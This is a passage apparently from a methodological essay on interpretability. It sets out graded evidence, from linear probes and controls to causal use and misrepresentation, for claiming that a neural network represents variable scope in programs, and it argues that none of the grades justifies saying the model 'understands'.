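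A network can meet a higher grade without meeting every lower one. For example, it could use a state that no linear probe can decode, which would make the third sentence true and the first false. If a model makes no mistakes on the test programs, the researcher has no failures to explain and would need harder programs to test for the fourth grade.

The word "semantic" is reasonable from the second grade, provided that it describes the property and the controls have ruled out differences in how programs are written that correlate with that property. Harding and Yetman both require a system to use information in order to represent it, so "the model represents scope" in their sense requires the third grade. The fourth grade supports the stronger claim that the model sometimes misrepresents scope. None of the four supports "understands", which would need evidence from many tasks, not just from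 one state.
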